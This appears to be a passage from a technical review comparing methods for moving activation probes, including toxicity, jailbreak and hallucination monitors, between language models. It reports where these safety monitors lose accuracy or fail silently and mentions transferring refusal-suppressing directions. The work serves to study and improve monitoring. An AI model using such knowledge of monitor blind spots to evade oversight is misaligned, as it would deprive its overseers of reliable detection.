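The researchers transferred probes for two concepts between three models in every direction, making twelve transfers. In each, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target's own probe's margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5), reaching an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. Fitting the map took no labels from the target model, but the researchers did use target labels to choose the best regularisation for the probe. This probably helped only slightly, because the best values were similar across models.

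These percentages understate the loss an operator would see, because AUROC has little room to rise near 1. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the two classes' scores. By the bell-curve formula in the section on rotated directions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 would drop to about 0.91 if it kept 70% of that distance. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 63% to 32%.

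Using the wrong rule did far more damage in some pairs than in others. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, compared with 86% to 91% with the correct rule. Probes moved into Llama or Qwen with the wrong rule kept 62% to 87%, so a developer who tested only those pairs might never notice the mistake.

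Procrustes did about as well as ridge in ten of the twelve pairs. It did worse when the researchers moved sentiment probes into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76% while ridge kept 86% and 91%. A rotation seems to account for much of the difference between these models, but ridge was the safer choice, at least with this much text.

Steering vectors transferred less reliably than probes. The researchers used the plain difference between class averages as the steering vector, and compared vectors at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text by the same small amount. Transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. In 11 of the 12 pairs, this was a smaller share than the matching probe kept. However, AUROC and steering effect are different quantities, and when the researchers measured probes by separation instead of AUROC, probes kept the larger share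 in only nine pairs. By the criteria the researchers had set in advance, nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive.

Even within one model, the best direction for steering is seldom the best for detection. Gemma's difference of averages for truthfulness was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.596, but adding it to the activations made true answers more likely relative to the best false ones. Successful steering transfer is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer, and it is mainly what Oozeer and colleagues and Bello and colleagues demonstrate.

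### Which layer corresponds to which

Before fitting a map, a developer has to decide which layer of the target model corresponds to the layer the old probe reads. The simplest rule is to match relative depth, pairing a layer halfway through one model with the layer halfway through the other. Sadeghi and Becker used this rule to pair layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen with layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Another fixed rule is to count back from the last layer.

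Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated most strongly with it on a small sample of text. This matched layer 6 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers to layer 10 of GPT-2 medium's 24, whereas matching by relative depth would have given layer 12.

Sudakov and colleagues question whether a layer has a single counterpart at all. Their method, MATCHA, learns to rebuild each source layer from a mixture of target layers. (Their paper uses "source" and "target" the other way round, and calls the model that owns the probe the target.) It works like this:

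1. MATCHA has a learned list of numbers, called a query, for each layer of the source model.
2. For a given text, it computes a similar list, called a key, from the target model's activation at each layer.
3. It compares each query with every key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. These say how much each target layer contributes to each source layer.
4. It averages the target's activations with those weights.
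5. It converts the averages to the source model's coordinates with one matrix, the same for all layers, followed by a small neural network.

Researchers can inspect the weights as a table of source layers against target layers. In most of the learned tables, source layers corresponded to target layers at roughly the same relative depth, but each source layer drew on a band of neighbouring target layers. The match became substantially worse when the researchers restricted each source layer to its most heavily weighted target layer.

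They trained MATCHA on about 1,000 prompts from LIMA, a varied set of instructions. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To test the maps, they converted the target's activation for each of 300 new prompts and looked for the nearest real activation from the source model. Recall@1 is the share of prompts where the nearest activation came from the same prompt. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

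In the second test, the researchers transferred a hallucination probe. They trained a probe at every layer of the source model to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question would be correct, then applied the best one to the target's converted activations.

| Target model compared with source | Recall@1, relative depth | Recall@1, MATCHA | Probe AUROC, relative depth | Probe AUROC, MATCHA |
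|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| More layers | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Fewer layers | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The relative-depth maps in this table used the same shared matrix and small network as MATCHA, so the comparison isolates the choice of layers. MATCHA's advantage in retrieval is large and consistent. Its advantage for probes is much smaller, and in the middle row it is within the variation between training runs. (The team also transferred directions that suppress refusals, where MATCHA's lead was wider.)

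Better reconstruction didn't reliably produce better probes. Sudakov and colleagues tried a version without the small neural network. Its reconstruction error wasn't among the two lowest for any pair, yet it gave the best transferred probe in 11 of the 42 pairs, compared with 9 for the full version. These results give little reason to prefer a nonlinear map for moving probes.

The layer weights also may not need to change with each text. Versions trained with fixed weights did worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the correspondence between layers depends on the input. But when they trained the full version and then froze its layer weights at their average, the frozen version had the lowest reconstruction error of any method in 21 pairs, compared with 15 for the full version. The frozen version sometimes failed badly, though. Its error when converting Qwen2.5-7B's activations to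 Gemma-2-2B's was 26.9, compared with 7.5 for the full version.

The choice affects what runs in deployment. With fixed weights and no neural network, the old probe still reduces to a linear one. Ignoring the rescaling of each layer, the score is the sum over target layers j of aⱼ(Mᵀw) · hⱼ, plus a constant, where aⱼ is the layer's weight. The new probe therefore uses the same direction at every layer, scaled by that layer's weight. With weights that depend on the text, there is no single equivalent probe, so the operator has to run the map on every prompt. That takes only about 0.06 milliseconds, but the map is one more component to maintain.

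### Why mapped probes did well in one study and poorly in another

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models from different companies and got AUROCs of roughly 0.9. Sudakov and colleagues used a more elaborate map and averaged below 0.7. This gap is much larger than any difference between layer-matching methods.

The maps don't seem to be the main problem. MATCHA's converted activations usually matched the right prompt among 300, so they contained plenty of information about the text. But a prompt is easy to recognise if the map preserves its topic, language and form. A hallucination probe relies on a weaker signal, which a map can lose with little effect on retrieval or total error.

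The type of label probably matters too. The truthfulness and sentiment probes used text labels, while the hallucination probes used behaviour labels. A probe trained on one model's mistakes may partly detect questions that are hard for that model, and even a perfect conversion couldn't turn that into information about another model's mistakes.

One result from Sadeghi and Becker complicates this explanation. They also transferred a probe for "unknown" questions, those for which none of a model's six answers was correct. These are behaviour labels, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, but the transferred probes still kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes. However, the models were allowed to answer "I don't know", and they did so on 68% to 92% of the positive examples. Questions that models tend to decline may be much easier to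 recognise than confident mistakes.

The models also differed. MATCHA's pairs included models with as few as a billion parameters, and results varied widely between pairs. With averaged layer weights, a probe from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.771 on the related Llama-3.2-3B. With the full version of MATCHA, a probe from Gemma-2-2B had an AUROC of only 0.567 on Llama-3.2-3B. Weak probes on the source model may partly explain this, since a transferred probe is unlikely to detect what the original missed.

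Even 0.69 is better than the near-random results that *CHORD* reported for hallucination detectors moved between model families without a map, although the models and questions were different. A probe with that score would still be a poor monitor. Together, the two studies suggest transferring probes for properties of the text first, since a map has a reasonable chance of working for them, and expecting much less from probes for a model's own errors.

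### How much text, and what kind

Nobody has established a minimum number of texts. The cross-family studies range from about 1,000 prompts in MATCHA to 12,800 texts in Sadeghi and Becker and 21,000 in Lee and Kondor.

The number of prompts needed depends on the map. Command-V, one of the methods that Sudakov and colleagues compared with MATCHA, fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. With only 1,000 prompts and activations of 1,500 numbers or more, such a regression can easily fit noise. When converting Llama-3.2-1B's activations to Qwen2.5-3B's, Command-V had an error of 49.5 on new prompts, while MATCHA's error was less than 1. MATCHA shares one matrix across all layers, so each prompt provides an example from every layer for fitting that matrix.

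Tokenisers also affect how many pairs of activations a text can supply. If both models split the text identically, every token gives a usable pair. If they don't, the tenth token may end a word in one model and stop mid-word in the other. Sadeghi and Becker, like Sudakov and colleagues, avoided this by using only the last token, when each model has read the whole text, but that leaves one pair per text. Cutting sentences in half, as Sadeghi and Becker did, is an easy way to get a second.

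Choosing texts with the right content is harder than collecting enough of them. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much of the variation in one model's activations their maps could predict from the other's. The maps predicted 48% to 70% of it on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes, with the lowest figure for truthfulness.

The probes worked surprisingly well despite this drop. A probe reads one direction out of thousands, and the map may predict that direction well even when it predicts most others badly. The map could just as easily predict most directions well but miss the one the probe reads, and the overall figure wouldn't reveal this, so the next section covers checks along the directions the probes read.

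Fitting the map with ridge regression on neutral text can weaken a safety probe. If a direction in the target's activations varies independently of the others, ridge multiplies its least-squares coefficient by S/(S + α), where α is the penalty strength and S is the sum of the direction's squared deviations from its average across the fitting texts. If α is 9, a direction for text length might have S = 991 and keep 99% of its coefficient. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones hardly varies in Wikipedia sentences, and if its S is 1, it keeps only 10%. The new probe would then give the harmfulness direction a tenth of the weight it should have, while any small weight on length would remain almost intact and could dominate the scores. Removing the penalty wouldn't help much, because least squares would have to estimate the harmfulness coefficient from a few examples that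 vary only slightly in that direction.

A better remedy is to include unlabelled text that varies in the relevant way, such as prompts from old red-teaming exercises and real traffic. The text should also use the deployed model's chat template, because the template appears in every conversation and a map fitted without it has to extrapolate on every prompt. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general internet text and mention chat-formatted data as future work, while Sadeghi and Becker used no chat template.

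## Checking whether a mapped probe covers the concept in question

An activation map can reproduce most of a model's activations and still miss the one direction that a probe reads. To address this, Lee and Kondor map only the directions used by a set of existing probes (a "bank"), then measure how much a new probe relies on others. They propose this measurement as a warning system that needs no labels from the target model, but their own results give good reasons to doubt it.

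### Keeping only what the probes read

Suppose each of a source model's activations has three numbers and the bank has two probes, w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0). The activations (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) both score 4 on the first probe and 2 on the second. They differ by (2, 0, −2), a multiple of (1, 0, −1), and moving an activation along that direction never changes either score.

With thousands of dimensions, unread directions are harder to spot. Lee and Kondor find them like this:

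1. Stack the probes' weights as the rows of a matrix W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the bank responds to it. In the example they are (0.71, 0, 0.71) with value 1.41, (0, 1, 0) with value 1, and (0.71, 0, −0.71) with value 0.
3. Discard every direction whose value is below a thousandth of the largest.
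4. Describe each source activation by its position along the remaining directions. Both activations above become (2.83, 2).
5. Run unlabelled texts through both models, and fit a ridge map from the target's activations to these shorter lists of numbers.

Lee and Kondor call the shorter description the probe-visible quotient. In algebra, a quotient is what remains after ignoring certain differences, here those that no probe in the bank can detect. The shorter description does not change the bank's scores. For example, 1.41 × 2.83 still gives the first probe's score of 4.

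They also prove that if two models linearly express the same set of concepts, an invertible linear map connects their quotients, whatever the rest of their activations look like. Unlike the linear-head theorem, this result doesn't require equal widths or matching outputs. But a developer without labels from the target model can't check that it expresses the same concepts.

For probes in the bank, the quotient doesn't improve on an ordinary activation map. Ridge regression fits each output separately, so discarding directions before the fit gives the same scores as discarding them afterwards. Lee and Kondor found that the two methods did equally well on bank probes with every amount of text they tried. The methods differ only for probes outside the bank.

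### Eleven probes from Qwen

Lee and Kondor trained a bank of 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five covered toxicity, jailbreaking, harmful content, sentiment and content that breaks a moderation policy, and six covered categories of harm from BeaverTails. They used the last token's activation, three-quarters of the way through each model, and fitted the maps on about 21,000 texts without using any labels from the target. These are the AUROCs on separate test texts:

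| Concept | Source | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

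The last column is a control, a network with the source model's design but random weights. Most probes did little better than guessing on it, so the map needs a trained model. The harmful-content probe scored 0.632, which suggests that some of its signal comes from surface features of the text.

Sentiment and toxicity transferred well to every trained model, but jailbreaking transferred poorly to Mistral. The choice of layer may matter. Averaged over the five concepts, probes from layer 21 of the source scored between 0.836 and 0.867 on Mistral, depending on the Mistral layer, while probes from layer 28 scored between 0.905 and 0.925. The researchers needed labels from Mistral to find this out.

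The texts used to fit the map mattered even more. When Lee and Kondor fitted a map to Qwen-3B on movie reviews alone, the sentiment probe scored 0.966, but the toxicity probe fell to 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe to 0.523. Using prompts from Toxic-chat instead raised those two scores to 0.902 and 0.941. This is consistent with the earlier warning about fitting maps on neutral text.

The average AUROC on Qwen-3B also rose with more text, from 0.734 with 100 texts to 0.755 with 5,000 and 0.843 with 20,000. Procrustes stayed below 0.76 throughout and did much worse than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

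Lee and Kondor also used the transferred bank to choose among a model's own completions. The target model generated eight completions for each of 461 prompts, and the system picked the one with the lowest risk score, or refused if all eight scored too high. According to a language-model judge, the share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 0.5% to 6% on Qwen-3B and from 0% to 5% on Mistral. The probes were therefore useful on text the target model generated, although Mistral still answered more than half of the harmful prompts.

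### How many labels the transfer saves

Lee and Kondor compared their transferred probes with new ones trained on small numbers of labelled activations from the target:

| Target and concept | Transferred, no target labels | Transferred, then adapted with 25 labels | New probe, 25 labels | New probe, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, toxicity | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.705 | 0.896 |
| Qwen-3B, sentiment | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.958 |
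| Mistral, toxicity | 0.926 | 0.877 | 0.685 | 0.912 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.846 | 0.975 |

The transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on 500 labels, or better. Adapting them with 25 labels made them worse, presumably because so few examples add more noise than information.

These two concepts transferred best, and a comparison for jailbreaking on Mistral would probably look quite different. Only about 7.5% of the toxicity prompts are toxic, so a set of 500 labels contains only about 38 toxic examples.

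A larger problem is that the developer in this experiment already has far more than 500 labels. The toxicity training set has about 5,000, and because these labels are attached to the texts, they apply to Mistral as well. The 21,000 "unlabelled" texts were the probes' training texts with the labels set aside. Once the developer has run these texts through Mistral to fit the map, the developer has labelled activations for every concept and could train new probes straight away.

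The experiment therefore shows that a map can work without target labels, but not that it saved any labelling. It would save labelling if the old labels had been lost, couldn't be shared, or described the source model's behaviour. In a smaller test with fully labelled targets, sentiment probes moved from Pythia-70M to two larger Pythia models had AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.875, about 0.01 lower than the 0.859 and 0.885 of the targets' own probes.

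### The in-span fraction

A developer with a working bank may want to move another probe later. Lee and Kondor propose first checking how much of the new probe's direction the bank can express. The bank's span is the set of directions that can be made by adding and scaling its probes. Any new probe v splits into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it, and

in-span fraction = (length of the part inside)² / (length of v)²

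In the three-dimensional example, v = (2, 1, 0) splits into (1, 1, 1), which is w₁ + w₂, and (1, 0, −1), which is the unread direction. The squared length of (1, 1, 1) is 3 and that of v is 5, so the in-span fraction is 3/5, or 0.6.

The quotient method keeps only the part of v inside the span, which in effect replaces v with (1, 1, 1). The original v scores the activations (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) as 8 and 4, but the shortened probe scores both as 6, so it cannot distinguish them.

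To test this on safety data, Lee and Kondor built a bank from toxicity, sentiment and six BeaverTails categories. They then moved probes for three other concepts, using both the quotient and an ordinary map of the full activations:

| Concept | In-span fraction | Qwen-3B, quotient | Qwen-3B, full map | Mistral, quotient | Mistral, full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
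| Sexually explicit | 0.020 | 0.760 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Overall harmful | 0.124 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Lee and Kondor see the lower quotient scores as an advantage. They think the privacy probe should do badly because the bank doesn't cover privacy, and that the full map's score of 0.929 hides this gap. But the privacy probe worked on Mistral, so a developer who relied on the quotient would have replaced a good monitor with a poor one.

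### What the drop measures

The low score would be useful if it revealed a problem with the transfer. Lee and Kondor's synthetic experiment is the best place to look for one, because they knew exactly what each model contained. They embedded the same eight hidden features in two artificial models and built a bank that covered five dimensions of them. They then turned a new concept gradually out of the bank's span and recorded how often each transferred probe classified randomly generated activations correctly, averaged over the two classes:

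| Angle from the span | In-span fraction | Quotient | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.827 | 0.995 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.749 | 0.995 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.668 | 0.994 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.508 | 0.994 |

Both models contained the concept at every angle, and the full map transferred it almost perfectly. The quotient's accuracy follows the formula 1 − θ/180, which gives 0.833 at 30 degrees and 0.667 at 60. For features distributed like these, this is the probability that two directions θ degrees apart put a random point on the same side. The loss in accuracy therefore comes from the part of the probe that the method discards, not from a problem with the second model.

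In real models too, the in-span fraction depends only on the source model's probes, so it would be the same for Mistral, Qwen-3B or the network with random weights. The jailbreaking and toxicity probes are both in the bank, so their in-span fractions are 1 by definition and the check gives no warning about either. Yet the jailbreaking probe scored 0.669 on Mistral, and the toxicity probe scored 0.596 on Qwen-3B when the map came from movie reviews.

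Lee and Kondor report that in-span fractions predict how well probes transfer through the quotient. Across 18 concepts, the correlation with AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.80 on the three targets. But 11 of these concepts were in the bank and had fractions of about 1, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between probes the method kept whole and probes it cut down. In another test, they removed each of 13 concepts from the bank in turn and transferred it using the other 12. The correlation calculated from the published figures for these concepts is only about 0.01 on Qwen-3B and 0.08 on Mistral.

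Results for individual concepts were erratic in these tests. Sentiment had almost nothing in common with the safety probes and, as predicted, its score fell to chance when its own probe was left out of the bank. Jailbreaking had an in-span fraction of only 0.17 in a similar test with the 11-probe bank, but on Mistral it scored 0.922 through the remaining probes, compared with 0.669 from its own complete probe. Lee and Kondor attribute this to jailbreaking's overlap with toxicity and harmful content. Much of what the original probe read in Qwen apparently made detection worse on Mistral, which no one could have learned from the in-span fraction.

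With the full map, which a developer would more likely use for a new probe, the fraction predicted very little. The correlation between lack of coverage and loss of AUROC was 0.09 on Qwen-3B, 0.07 on Qwen-14B and 0.40 on Mistral, and none of these differed significantly from zero. Lee and Kondor conclude that the fraction is a diagnostic specifically for the quotient method. A critic can reply that it mainly predicts damage the quotient method causes.

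The fraction also depends on how the source model scales its activations. In the earlier example, suppose the activations were three times as large along the unread direction (1, 0, −1). A probe with a third of the original weight in that direction would give the same scores, but its in-span fraction would be 0.93 instead of 0.6. Similarly, Tsatsos found that the angle between two models' safety directions didn't predict how much accuracy a reused probe lost. Both measures treat all directions alike, though the activations may vary a lot along some and hardly at all along others.

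### What the "silent-failure rate" counts

Lee and Kondor turn the in-span fraction into a rule for deployment. If a new probe's fraction is at least 0.05, the developer may deploy it, and otherwise the developer holds it back. They then report a "silent-failure rate", the share of concepts that meet two conditions:

- the in-span fraction is below 0.05;
- the full map gives an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models.

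Five of 21 concepts (23.8%) met both conditions with the 11-probe bank, compared with eight (38.1%) with a five-probe bank.

The "silent failure" rate counts concepts that transferred successfully by the researchers' own standard but had no certificate from the bank in advance. It excludes probes that had a certificate and then did badly, such as the jailbreaking probe on Mistral. A developer who followed the rule would have deployed that probe and held back five that passed the 0.75 standard on every target.

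Lee and Kondor argue that an uncovered concept may transfer through correlations with other concepts instead of through its own direction, in which case the transferred probe might fail on other traffic. This is a reasonable worry about any map, but the full map is at least meant to convert the probe's own direction, while the quotient can use only the related concepts. In the synthetic test, the full map transferred a concept that had no overlap with the bank.

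Using the quotient also lowers AUROC for the probes that pass. Compared with the full map, the average drop was 0.011 to 0.027 with the 11-probe bank and 0.043 to 0.066 with the five-probe bank. Developers who want the warning could avoid this loss by calculating the in-span fraction and then using the full map.

### What a certificate is worth without target labels

The coverage idea is sounder if a developer has first tested all 11 of the bank's probes on the target and found that their scores closely match those on the source. The developer could then trust many other probes without testing them, because a new probe that lies entirely within the span is a weighted sum of the old ones, and its score is the same weighted sum of theirs. Its scores on the two models should therefore match too, unless the weights are large enough to magnify small errors.

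The threshold of 0.05 is much too low for this. A probe with that in-span fraction lies 77 degrees from the span, and the quotient's accuracy in the synthetic test was only 0.587 at 75 degrees. A threshold near 1 would support the argument, but few new probes would reach it. None of the 13 removed concepts had a fraction above 0.29.

A developer who can still run the source model can check more directly, without labels, by running new texts through both models and comparing the old probe's decisions with the transferred probe's. If the correct label depends only on the text, the transferred probe's errors can't outnumber the old probe's errors plus the disagreements. For example, if the old probe is wrong on 30 of 1,000 texts and the two probes disagree on 10, the transferred probe is wrong on at most 40.

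Unlike the in-span fraction, this check uses the target model's activations and the direction that the probe reads. But it is a weak test for rare harms. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts are harmful, the probes could agree on 99% of the texts while the transferred probe misses every harmful one. The check also doesn't work for behaviour labels, since a transferred probe could agree perfectly with the old one and still be wrong about the new model.

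No method can fill this gap without further assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data don't determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data unless one assumes something about how the data changed.

Suppose a probe flags 90% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, in a test with equal numbers of each. On new, unlabelled data it flags 34% of texts. If the harmful share of flagged texts and the harmful share of unflagged texts are both the same as in the test, the probe's error rate is 13.5%. If instead it still flags 90% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, a fifth of the new texts are harmful and the error rate is 18%. The unlabelled scores fit both assumptions equally well.

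A certificate is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about the new model. Bakker and Louizos rely on a more testable assumption. They try each probe on other models for which they have labels and choose the one that does best. This shows whether a probe has worked after a change of model before, though it may still fail on the next one. When the labels describe the text, developers can test the probe directly by running the old labelled test set through the new model, as Lee and Kondor did to obtain every AUROC reported here.

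## Describing activations by their distance to shared examples

To fit an activation map, a developer has to run thousands of texts through both models, and the map can still miss the direction that the probe uses. The developer can instead pick a few hundred example texts, called anchors, run them through every model, and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. The probe takes these angles as its input, so it can run, with no fitting, on any model that has processed the anchors.

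### From coordinates to angles

The idea comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They trained a small image network several times on the same handwritten digits, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. The network's representations of the digits had nearly the same arrangement each time, but were rotated differently. They therefore described each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and called the resulting list of numbers a relative representation.

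They also tried relative representations on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors made from different training data. They used 300 words as anchors and compared the two sets on about 20,000 words. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors rose from about 0.01 for the original vectors to 0.86 for the relative representations.

In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos applied the idea to probes on language models. They use the angle itself instead of its cosine:

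angle(h, a) = arccos( h · a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) )

h is the activation for the text being checked, a is the activation for an anchor, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The angle between h and a is 0 if they point the same way, π/2 (about 1.57) if they are perpendicular, and π if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a second model's activations are those of the first, rotated by 90 degrees:

| | First model | Second model | Angle to the text, in both |
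|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.64 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0.93 |
| Anchor 3 | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) | 1.57 |

An ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) scores the text as 4 in the first model and −3 in the second. A probe on the angles with weights (−1, 0, 1) scores it as −0.64 + 1.57 = 0.93 in both models.

To move a probe this way, the developer:

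1. picks anchors from the source model's training texts and stores their activations in the source model;
2. computes each labelled training text's angles to the anchors and fits a linear probe to them;
3. runs the same anchors, in the same order, through the target model and stores those activations;
4. computes each new text's angles to the target's anchor activations and applies the old probe.

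Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety, fewer than the 1,000 to 21,000 texts used for the cross-family activation maps. In the main trivia and safety tests, they took each anchor's activation at the end of the prompt, so the target model doesn't have to generate a response to any anchor.

Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles reduced accuracy little, if at all, when the probe was used on the model it was trained on. In trivia, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer changed by at most 0.014. AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.949 on BeaverTails and from 0.886 to 0.875 on Toxic-chat. In maths, it rose from 0.779 to 0.818.

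### Joining all the layers

If angles were measured at only one layer, the developer would still have to match layers between models. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by joining a text's activations from every layer into one vector before measuring angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Another model's vector can have a different length because each angle is between two vectors from the same model.

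Comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications, or roughly 1% of the work the model itself does for that token.

The layers don't count equally in the joined vector. If uₗ and vₗ are the parts of two joined vectors u and v that come from layer l, then

cos(u, v) = Σₗ (‖uₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)) · cos(uₗ, vₗ)

Each layer's cosine is weighted by the product of the lengths of the two activations being compared, and Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers first. The residual stream is a running sum, so its activations usually get longer with depth. If their length rose evenly from 1 at the first layer to 32 at the last, the last eight layers would have 57% of the weight and the first sixteen only 13%. The developer no longer chooses a layer, but each layer's weight depends on the model's scaling, so the method may emphasise different depths in different models.

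Probes using all the layers joined together were about as accurate as probes using one well-chosen layer. When Bakker and Louizos used labelled data from the source models to select a single layer, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.864 on BeaverTails, the same as with all layers. Single-layer probes were slightly worse on Toxic-chat (0.820 against 0.836) and slightly better in maths (0.785 against 0.780).

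The difference was much larger after fine-tuning. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse unsafe requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.048 to 0.081, and that of probes on angles from a single layer by 0.065 to 0.130. Probes on angles from six joined layers lost at most 0.012. Angles alone evidently don't protect a probe from an update. Joining the layers may explain the smaller loss, but the comparison didn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers.

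### Choosing which probe to move

A developer who has already labelled activations from several models has several probes to choose from. Bakker and Louizos choose one with a method they call source calibration. To move a safety probe to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they start with the probes from the five other models in their pool. They test each probe on the other four of those models, using labelled validation examples, and average its AUROC scores. They then transfer the probe with the highest average to Llama, without using any Llama labels to choose it.

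On BeaverTails, calibration raised the average AUROC of transferred probes from 0.811 to 0.864. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding Mistral-7B as a source of probes. Across the two safety datasets, Mistral's probes averaged 0.664 on other models, while probes from the other five models averaged between 0.821 and 0.876. Mistral's BeaverTails probe scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

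Choosing between just two source models gave an average of 0.865 on BeaverTails. But both models need labels, and the developer must have paid separately for each model's behaviour labels. The choice can also be unstable. Over three repetitions with different random seeds, the calibrated BeaverTails average had a standard error of 0.046, compared with 0.012 for the average of all the probes.

### What transferred

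These are the AUROCs within the original pools of models. The last column gives the share of the own probe's margin over 0.5 that remained after calibrated transfer:

| Task | Target's own anchored probe | Average transfer | Calibrated transfer | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, the model's answer | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Trivia, the correct answer | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 91% |
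| BeaverTails, unsafe completion | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe completion | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Maths, correct solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

Together, the two safety datasets kept 85%. The safety and maths rows matter most for the cost of labelling because they use behaviour labels. In maths, the transferred probes matched the 0.779 AUROC of ordinary single-layer probes trained on the target's own labelled activations.

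Recall fell further than one would expect from AUROC. At a 10% false-positive rate, the target model's own anchored probe caught 82.0% of unsafe BeaverTails completions and the calibrated transfer caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, recall fell from 65.9% to 53.0%. A 10% false-positive rate is high for a monitor on ordinary traffic, where an operator might allow 1% or less.

The trivia results for correct answers need a more careful reading, because a probe could predict the correct answer by detecting which answer the model prefers, provided the model is usually right. Calibrated transfer lowered the score only from 0.994 to 0.993 on two-choice SciQ questions, where the models were right 95.8% of the time, but from 0.891 to 0.731 on two-choice TruthfulQA, where they were right only 68.8% of the time.

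This would also explain why the other models' probes failed on Llama-3.2-3B in TruthfulQA. That model was right only slightly more often than chance, so its preferred answer is a weak indicator of the correct one. Its activations contained better information about the correct answer, but only its own probe detected it.

Bakker and Louizos found that probes transferred better to more accurate target models, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Some of this correlation only reflects differences in difficulty between datasets, but the six models also ranked in the same order on both measures within two-choice TruthfulQA.

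The transfer from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one fits the same pattern. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the small model's probe did far better on the large model than on the small one, and its AUROC of 0.948 nearly matched the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. If the probe detects the model's preferred answer, it should do better on a model that is right more often. Bakker and Louizos's explanation is that the large model adds finer distinctions. Both explanations may be true, and testing only on questions the large model gets wrong could help separate them.

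They also propose developing probes on the small model because it takes much less computation to run. For this task, which uses text labels, computation is the only saving. During development, the large model processes 300 or 1,000 anchor texts instead of a training set of 600 to 6,000 texts.

### Where transfer failed

Bakker and Louizos also moved the safety probes to three newer models outside the original pool. They completed source calibration before looking at any labels from these models.

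| Target | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are unreliable because these models rarely wrote unsafe completions. At GPT-OSS's rate of 1.5%, a test of 200 completions contains about three unsafe ones, and its score of 0.575 has a standard error of 0.126. But rarity can't be the only problem, because on Toxic-chat all three models wrote unsafe completions about as often as the original six, and the probe for Gemma still lost 0.143 on average, though this loss varied a lot between repetitions.

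Low ability doesn't explain these losses either. On trivia questions, probes for the correct answer averaged 0.936 on Gemma and 0.944 on GPT-OSS, higher than on the original models.

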